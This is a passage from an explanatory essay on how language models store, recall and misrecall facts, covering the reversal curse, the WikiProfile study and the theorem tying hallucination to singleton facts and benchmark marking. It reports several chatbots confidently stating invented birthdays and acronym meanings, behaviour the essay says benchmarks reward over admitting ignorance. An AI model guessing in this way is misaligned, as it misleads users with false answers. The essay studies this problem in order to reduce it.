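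Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked well in nearly every layer they tried, including layers that didn't seem to hold the fact. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others. The restoration test still shows where hidden states carry a fact during recall, but it doesn't show where a change to the weights will alter the answer.

More recent work suggests that edits often hide the old fact instead of replacing it. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and a related method, MEMIT, redirect attention so that the model no longer retrieves the original fact. A small set of changes, learned from a few edited facts, can restore the original versions of other edited facts. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers original answers through prompting alone.

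Edits can also be cruder than the Eiffel Tower example suggests. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models often give the new answer even when the question is negated and that answer is wrong. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) finds that some editing methods change a model's memory while others mostly change its output, and that implanted facts are more fragile than those learned in pre-training.

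Even so, the effects of an edit go beyond a single word. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found that when a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, features related to Roman history and mythology appeared inside the model and those related to French history disappeared. So the experiments support the claim that models use associations linked to a subject, but they are poor evidence of where the weights store a particular fact or whether an edit has removed it.

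### When facts and confident errors appear in training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used invented biographies to track how such associations form. They tested each person's facts in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed just by reciting a sentence. They compared the model's average penalty with the lowest average penalty possible using only how common each answer is, with no information about the individual. For the dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, that minimum would be about 16 bits.

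The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned which answers are common, so it could predict a plausible date for anyone. Its performance then plateaued for a long time, and the length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, it began to learn which date belonged to whom.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the name when it had to predict a fact. Until it did, the training signal from a wrongly predicted date was spread over irrelevant words and hardly reached the name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

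The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. This may partly explain why celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, since a model can learn how to recall facts about a few people who appear often and then use the same process for everyone else.

The model started to hallucinate when it started to learn facts about individuals. Given the name of someone who was not in its training data, it now confidently predicted a wrong answer instead of spreading its probability over all plausible ones. Its predictions about such people were therefore worse than those of a model that had learned no facts about individuals.

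The lookup table suggests why this could happen. Multiplying W by a key gives some value even if the model has never seen that key, and a new name may resemble the keys of people it has learned about. The table has no entry for "unknown". However, the model was less confident on average about strangers than about people it had seen, so its probabilities contained some information about whether a person was new.

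When Zucchet and colleagues trained an already trained model on new individuals, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward networks. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped only partly.

These experiments used a model with 44 million weights and very regular text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tracked how models with up to a billion weights learned facts from Wikipedia. The models learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but also forgot them more often during training. They learned facts better from passages that named the subject than from ones that used a pronoun or description, which fits the importance of names in the earlier experiments.

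*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) inserted invented biographies among ordinary web documents and found that training with less precise numbers, which saves computing power, slows the learning of rare facts. The average penalty over all text can hide this slowdown because rare facts make up so little of the text.

### When a stored date is a fact about a person

Zucchet and colleagues call something knowledge if the model has stored it independently of the wording in which it appeared. Meng and colleagues add that changing it should affect statements about its subject but not about other subjects. By these standards, a date in the weights behaves like a fact about Anya if her name is enough to retrieve it, however the prompt is worded, and if changing it changes the answers about her but not about other people. If the model needs the words that originally came before the date to retrieve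 it, the date behaves like part of a memorised sequence.

The difference is one of degree. Models trained on one fixed biography per person answered a third of the questions about birth dates correctly, and a model that could give nearly every date still had trouble classifying the month as even or odd.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the way a model stored facts depended mainly on how varied the texts were. Einstein's life has been described in many different texts. For someone with a single short biography, the variety in other people's biographies may still help, as the celebrity experiment shows, but the models in these experiments were trained on each biography hundreds of times. A birthday that appears only once in the training data may never be stored in a model's weights in either form.

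## Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights contain the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. When asked where the rock band Oasis played their first gig, a model can correctly name the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, but get the answer wrong when asked which famous band played their first gig there. Both questions are about the same event, so the weights must contain the information in some form.

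Both sides of the dispute can explain this kind of error. A model that had learned only which words follow which would do well on questions that match the order of its training text and badly on others. But people also fail to recall names that they recognise on hearing them, and we don't conclude from this that they learned only sequences of words.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences began with the description, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others began with the name. When the researchers then gave the model a description and asked for the name, it was right 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had come first in the training sentence, and never if the name had come first.

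For the second group, when given the description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than another invented name chosen at random. Thirty paraphrases of each sentence didn't help, and neither did a larger model.

GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. For 1,000 celebrities, it identified a parent 79 per cent of the time, but it identified the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This test is less conclusive because the researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training data mentioned the parent first.

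Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. They have trouble reversing facts stored in their weights, and the way they are trained explains much of this. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not "Oasis" from "Boardwalk", because the band's name comes first.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods can overcome the reversal curse, but only if the model has to predict whatever came first in the original sentence. Even then, probes suggested that the model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) overcomes the curse by changing only the training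 data, so the curse is not an unavoidable result of next-token prediction.

### Encoding a fact and knowing it

To find out how many errors come from failed recall, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

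- Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. The model receives the opening of the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it, or it receives much the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name.
- Four questions leave out the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words (direct questions), and two ask for the band he formed (reverse questions).
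- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with four possible answers each.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. Thinking here means that the model writes intermediate text before its final answer. Another model graded the answers, and each question q received a score:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

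Refusals and partly right answers don't count for or against a model. A model encodes a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions asked with the passage. It must do this without thinking, because thinking might let it work out the answer from other facts. A model knows a fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four open questions asked without the passage.

Calderon and colleagues use these definitions to sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of small models from Google, and its 27B and 1B versions have 27 billion and 1 billion weights.

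| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

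Calderon and Yona (2026), summarising their paper *Empty shelves or lost keys?* in August, report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. The models fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Most of their remaining errors on this test therefore concern facts they encode.

Larger size seems to help the Gemma models both store and recall facts. Between the smaller and the larger model, the share of facts that the model fails to encode falls from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share that it encodes but fails to recall rises from 13 to 32 per cent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size does more for storage than for recall. But the larger model encodes far more facts, so there are more that it can fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fall from about 90 to 41 per cent.

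### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how well known each fact is. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least popular fifth. The gap in recall is much larger. When it answers without thinking, the model recalls 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it encodes and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

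Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 answers direct questions about 82.9 per cent of the facts it encodes, but reverse questions about only 74 per cent. Thinking reduces this gap from nine percentage points to two. The gap disappears on multiple-choice questions, where nine of the thirteen models do better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four do about equally well.

By contrast, the wording of a question made little difference. The researchers compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This is evidence against the idea that models can only match strings of words they have seen, though the order of the two names in a question still matters.

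The recall problem is large partly because of how knowing is defined. A model has to answer only one question correctly to count as encoding a fact, but four to count as knowing it. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 per cent of the facts they didn't know. Someone who asks only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, would therefore see a lower rate of recall failure than the headline figures.

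### Whether the passage gives the answer away

One could object that the encoding test is too easy. The passages average 116 words, and the one about Love and Money names the other three members and the city where they formed the band. A model might use these clues to guess the bassist without having stored his name.

The passage never contains the answer, and the researchers tried to select facts that nobody could guess from it. They seem to have mostly succeeded, because Gemma 3 1B received the same passages and encoded only 14 per cent of the facts. A larger model might make better use of the same clues. But encoding remains close to complete in the strongest models even when the required score is raised from 0.5 to 0.99, which would be surprising if many of their answers were guesses.

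Thinking provides another check on the encoding test, since the model does it without seeing the passage. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but didn't know directly, compared with less than 20 per cent of the facts they didn't encode. This suggests that the test identifies facts that are really in the weights, although facts that are easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to work out without it.

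A stronger version of the objection is that the passage might help a model recite a text it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a single fixed biography without having linked most of its facts to the person's name, yet WikiProfile would count most of those facts as encoded.

Calderon and colleagues compare recall failures to lost keys, which suggests that the fact is intact but inaccessible. That may be true of some failures, but in others the weights may contain a sentence about Oasis without a usable link between the band and the club. The encoding test cannot distinguish these cases.

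### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Recalling where a band first played takes no calculation, so it isn't obvious why writing more text before answering should help a model. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models that can answer with or without thinking. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions and checked whether at least one was right.

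For some facts this would be a generous measure. If a model picked dates at random, it would hit someone's birthday at least once in 100 tries about 24 per cent of the time:

1 − (364/365)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

The researchers took half of the questions from categories chosen because they have many possible answers, and they compared results with and without thinking over the same number of tries. Thinking improved the results for all three models and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions that got a right answer.

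Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised the model's accuracy on a single try from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less.

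Every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. That would help if a recalled fact often reaches the last token too late for the model to do much with it, as the experiments with birth months suggested. But on the first set of questions, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

Related facts help the model recall an answer more than filler does. Without thinking, the model gave "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from thinking text like this, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with the question. Even with thinking switched off, the model did much better with these facts than with filler of the same length. Listing related facts may give the model the kind of context that a Wikipedia passage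 provides in the encoding test.

The facts it lists may also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web:

| Questions | Right answers when all the listed facts were true | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The effect seemed smaller but was still there. Plotting the two success rates against each other gave slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Some of the apparent effect may be noise, because a rate could be based on as few as ten attempts, and such noise flattens a slope. The researchers didn't insert false facts themselves, so the evidence that false facts cause wrong answers is only suggestive.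 A causal effect would make sense, since a false statement becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

Models don't always reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that they recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), further training that rewards a model's own occasional right answers can help it recall those answers directly and reliably, without adding new facts. However, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested obscure facts for which sources give more than one account, and found that more thinking didn't consistently help models recall all of the accounts.

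### Looking for the right answer inside the model

All this evidence comes from what models write. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer in the hidden states of eight smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, when the models answered questions wrongly. They tested whether a probe could pick out the first token of the right answer from the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

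The probe succeeded in 27 to 31 per cent of the failures, while a control probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10 to 15 per cent. So in some failures, the hidden states contain information about the right answer. The probe did not detect this information in most failures, which fits the finding that small models fail to encode many facts.

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state to support the right token as strongly as it typically does when the model succeeds. This put the right token first in 83 to 92 per cent of the failures, but the model went on to write the whole answer correctly in only 31 to 38 per cent of cases. A model pushed to begin with "New", for example, can still name the wrong city. The edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact, because the researchers had to know the answer to make the edit, and it also worked when the probe had found nothing.

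Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example when the prompt used "Question" and "Answer" instead of "Q" and "A". Copying the hidden state from about three-quarters of the way through the successful run into the failed one made the right first token rank first in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the state came from a different question. The samples are small, at 18 to 45 pairs per model, but in these cases the weights held useful information about the answer, and the format determined whether it reached the output.

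This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that wording had no overall effect. One phrasing may help with some facts and hurt with others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

### A link that is easier to follow in one direction

Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice results as evidence that the links models store between two things work in both directions. They argue that if the link ran only from the band to the bassist, reverse questions should be difficult in any format.

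I​t seems to me a weaker argument than it looks, because the options include the band's name.

A model that learned the link from band to bassist can read "Love and Money" among the options, recall the band's bassist, and match him with the name in the question. Recognising the right answer therefore requires only a one-way link. This also fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store the two directions separately.

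Even a one-way link is more than a memorised sequence. The multiple-choice question puts Paterson's name before the band's and leaves out most of the words that lead up to it in Wikipedia, but the models can connect the two names. For many facts, then, the models seem to have more than a string of words but less than a relation they can use equally well in both directions.

People usually ask birthday questions in the easier direction, naming a person and asking for the date. The reverse question makes little sense, because many people were born on any given day. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes more generally that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid question.

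DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It may have failed to recall the date or never stored it. One could test this by giving the model the opening of a biography, up to the point where it states his date of birth. If the model still got the date wrong, more thinking would be unlikely to help.

The high encoding rates on WikiProfile are a poor guide to how well models encode obscure facts, because Wikipedia covers relatively prominent ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds that whether a model knows a fact depends on how many training documents state it and attach it to the right name, and that only the largest models know the hardest facts. For example, a widely cited researcher's birthday may appear in very few documents.

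## An obscure person's birthday and why models guess

On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three wrong dates: 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01.

The model gave three different dates, so it had probably spread its probability over many dates, as we would expect from a model with little or no information about this birthday. If it had put 90 per cent of its probability on one date, three random draws would have produced three different dates less than 3 per cent of the time. But the app shows only the date it draws, and "15-06" looks the same whether its probability was 98 per cent or a fraction of 1 per cent.

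Models had a little more information about Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT correctly placed it at Carnegie Mellon University but dated it 2002 instead of 2001 and got the title wrong. A Llama model placed it at MIT in 2007.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two parts. The first shows why a model pre-trained only on true statements would still write false ones. The second concerns the tests developers use after pre-training, which give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know.

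### Sorting valid statements from errors

The first part rests on the idea that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a pile of statements in which half come from error-free training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A classifier has to mark each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every model,

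err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of the pile it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof considers the two mistakes a classifier can make, one of which is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. The model gives an accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the pile.

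The classifier might also reject a valid statement because the model gave it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to the statements the classifier rejects matches how often such statements occur in real text. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must be the probability of errors.

Take someone whose birthday never appears in the training data. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the errors and wrong for the true birthdays, so it misclassifies half of the pile. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. With δ = 0, the bound is

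2 × 0.5 − 2/364 ≈ 99.5 per cent

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7 per cent.

### Counting the facts that appear once

A model has to guess more often when its training data leave out more facts. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 can estimate their share. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent.

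Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. One of their examples is the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule determines whether it is true, and at most one text is likely to mention it. Facts of this kind that appear exactly once in the training data are singletons. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

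hallucination rate ≥ share of singletons − miscalibration − 300 × facts / possible hallucinations − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The result assumes that the documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, that they are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to come up in future text.

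The third term is negligible for people's lunches, because so many false statements about them are possible, but it is large for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is above zero only if more than 82 per cent of the facts are singletons.

The result is also weaker without the assumption that unseen facts are equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the correction then grows with the number of training documents, so the bound becomes uninformative for a large enough collection. The paper derives further lower bounds to complement it.

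Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that works for birthdays. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, state it, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the training texts give either that answer or an abstention. For any method that learns from N examples, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

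err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of singletons divided by N, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, the second term is only 2/364, or about half a percentage point. They also show that an efficient, perfectly calibrated method can achieve

err ≤ sr − sr / (max|E| + 1) + 13 / √N

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. With enough data the two bounds nearly meet, so the singleton rate is close to the best error rate that a calibrated model can be sure of reaching.

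The assumptions fit birthdays fairly well. Birth dates aren't perfectly uniform over the year, and twins usually share one, but knowing other people's birthdays almost never helps to predict Kalai's.

### A thousand people and two hundred singletons

The usual summary of the theorem is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model will get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. Readers can easily misunderstand what the percentages refer to.

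Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the training data mention their birthdays 1,000 times in total. Eighty well-known people have ten mentions each, 200 people have one each, and the other 720 have none. The singleton rate is the number of people mentioned once divided by the total number of mentions, not the number of people, so here it is 200/1,000, or 20 per cent. If the other 800 people had ten mentions each, there would be 8,200 mentions and the singleton rate would be 2.4 per cent, although 200 people would still be mentioned once.

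The 20 per cent estimates how often a further text would give the birthday of one of the 720 missing people, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model will get the singletons wrong. A model with a perfect memory would get all 280 people in the data right, including the 200 it had read about once, and would still have to guess for the other 720. Real models also forget or fail to store many of the facts they see only once, which adds to the errors the theorem implies.

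The error rate also assumes that people ask about each person as often as texts mention them. If someone instead asked once about each of the 1,000 people, and the model with a perfect memory never abstained, it would be wrong about 72 per cent of the time.

With only 1,000 mentions, the term for sample size is 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million mentions and the same singleton rate, it falls to about 0.015. For a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound is then

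0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

At least 18 per cent of its answers would be wrong, and the best method could keep the figure to about 20.1 per cent.

Outsiders cannot easily work out the singleton rate of a commercial model's training data. Kalai and Vempala note that developers remove duplicates from these data, and that in many collections the share of items appearing exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

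### Calibrated and still ignorant

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much information. Someone who gives the year's average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

A model that guesses uniformly about birthdays is calibrated in the same way. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, and over many people each date is right one time in 365. Yet it has removed none of the 8.5 bits of uncertainty about anyone's birthday.

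Pre-training pushes models towards calibration. Suppose a model gives the responses above the threshold a combined probability of 30 per cent, but those responses occur 40 per cent of the time in real texts. Then δ is 0.1, and scaling up their probabilities would lower the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the penalty with respect to this scaling, so δ is zero when training can no longer improve the model by scaling these probabilities.

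In this theory, calibration concerns how well a model predicts text, not how well it judges its own answers. A model that always wrote "I don't know" after "was born on" would never state a false birthday, but it would predict biographies very poorly, because they don't continue that way. If the texts always gave a date, its δ would be 1, and the lower bound on its errors would vanish.

Adding abstentions to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already covers data that contains them. Roughly speaking, a calibrated model learns to write "I don't know" as often as the training texts do, but not necessarily in the cases where the model itself lacks the answer.

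Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate, though their paper's title is easy to misread that way. A system that answered from a database or a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training can also move a chatbot's answers away from what the training texts would contain. OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that the post-trained model was less so.

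### Errors with other causes

The theorem gives a minimum for one kind of error. Language models are also notorious for inventing references to articles and books, but most publications appear several times, on the author's web page, in reference lists and in library catalogues. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, so missing data can't explain most of these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since the weights have to store much more than titles. The encoding and recall failures on WikiProfile are consistent with this.

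A model can also be poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably gets it right. More data about words might not have helped DeepSeek-V3 much, but spelling out a person's name would not help a model find their birthday.

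Some errors come from the training data. A model that has read a myth many times may repeat it. Kalai and colleagues leave this cause out of the theorem to show that hallucinations would occur even without it.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards a guess

DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained chatbot, so a bound for calibrated base models doesn't directly explain its behaviour. Its developers could have trained it to reply "I don't know" to questions like the one about Kalai. Six months later, in November 2025, Kalai and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

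Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. However unsure a model is, guessing never lowers its expected score.

Some school exams solve this problem by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Suppose we want a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, the expected score is

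p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, and a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 − 3 × 364/365, or about −2.99. The table shows the expected score for that guess and for an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Random birthday | Answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
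| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues then surveyed ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of them mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, and SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair software. The exception, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while under the guidelines a "fair" reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

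Two OpenAI models show how much such marking can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. In the third row, where the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered an additional 62 per cent or so of the test's questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined, whereas it had been right on 43 per cent of those it chose to answer. It had therefore been abstaining mostly where it lacked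 the answer, which means it has usable information about the limits of its information.

The evidence that scoring causes hallucination is less direct than the mathematics. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, so they plausibly end up favouring models that guess. But Kalai and colleagues did not train similar models under different marking schemes and compare them. Some of the benchmarks they surveyed, such as SWE-bench, also have little to do with recalling facts, and it isn't clear how much a habit of always attempting software repairs would lead a model to guess birthdays.

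### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question. They call this an open rubric. They want developers to use it in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test is easily outweighed by all the tests that reward guessing.

They tried this with four models released in 2025 and a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. This would probably have stopped DeepSeek-V3 from giving a birthday for Kalai, since no two of its answers matched. The results on SimpleQA without an open rubric were as follows, with the shares of wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

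| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

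With open rubrics, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where each model had to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty also made the models abstain more, but not enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. An instruction in the prompt evidently can't replace training that teaches a model when to abstain. DeepSeek-V3's failure to follow "if you know" is a small example of this.

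### A guess, a dream or a model of language

In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander compares a hallucinating model to a student who guesses rather than leave a question blank. The student in his example slept through the lessons on the cotton gin, so he credits it to Thomas Edison and describes it as a cheap spirit made from cotton. Most students would be too embarrassed to try this for a tiny chance of a mark, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model. Alexander argues that hallucination is a familiar human strategy and not evidence of blind pattern-matching.

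This fits the birthday case well, but he slightly misdescribes pre-training when he writes that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong date gets a higher training penalty than one that spreads it evenly across dates. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for representing its uncertainty accurately, and a definite answer appears only when the program draws a date from those probabilities. His exam comparison is closer to later training that marks answers right or wrong.

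In 2023 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote instead that hallucination is in some sense all that language models do, and that we object only when the result is false. A model does draw tokens from its probabilities in the same way for Einstein's birthday as for Kalai's. But calling every output a hallucination doesn't explain why models usually get Einstein's birthday right and Kalai's wrong, whereas the singleton rate does.

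Kalai and colleagues trace errors to pre-training, which fits a model to the distribution of language. They partly agree, then, with those who describe language models as models of language and not of truth. But their theorem assumes that the training texts contain no false statements, so a perfect model of that language would never write a false birthday. Errors arise because the model has seen only a finite sample of the texts. The contrast between language and truth is more useful for explaining why models repeat common myths that appear in the texts themselves.

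### Missing information and the correlational view

The lower bound holds for any method of learning from the training examples, whether it counts words or builds a detailed model of the world. If a person with a perfect memory read the same texts and had to write a birthday for everyone, in the proportions found in real text, she would also get wrong the birthdays that the texts didn't include.

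The birthday error can't show that a model has learned only correlations. According to the correlational argument, models hallucinate because nothing links their symbols to the things those symbols stand for. But a robot with cameras and years of experience among people still wouldn't know Kalai's birthday unless it met him or someone told it the date.

The theorem also gives little support to the claim that right answers are luck. It sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear repeatedly, such as the capitals of countries. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow from a rule, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523.

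The theorem isn't evidence that models represent knowledge either, because it concerns what information the data supply, not how a model represents that information. A table of every birthday in the training data, combined with a random choice of date for everyone else, would do about as well as the theorem allows, and nobody would say the table understands birthdays.

A defender of the correlational view can still object that models often fail to say "I don't know", whereas a person who lacks a fact usually notices and can say so. Kalai and colleagues explain why neither pre-training nor ordinary benchmarks would teach a model to admit ignorance, but this leaves open whether the model has the information it would need to do so. GPT-5-mini's well-placed abstentions suggest that at least some models do.

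### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

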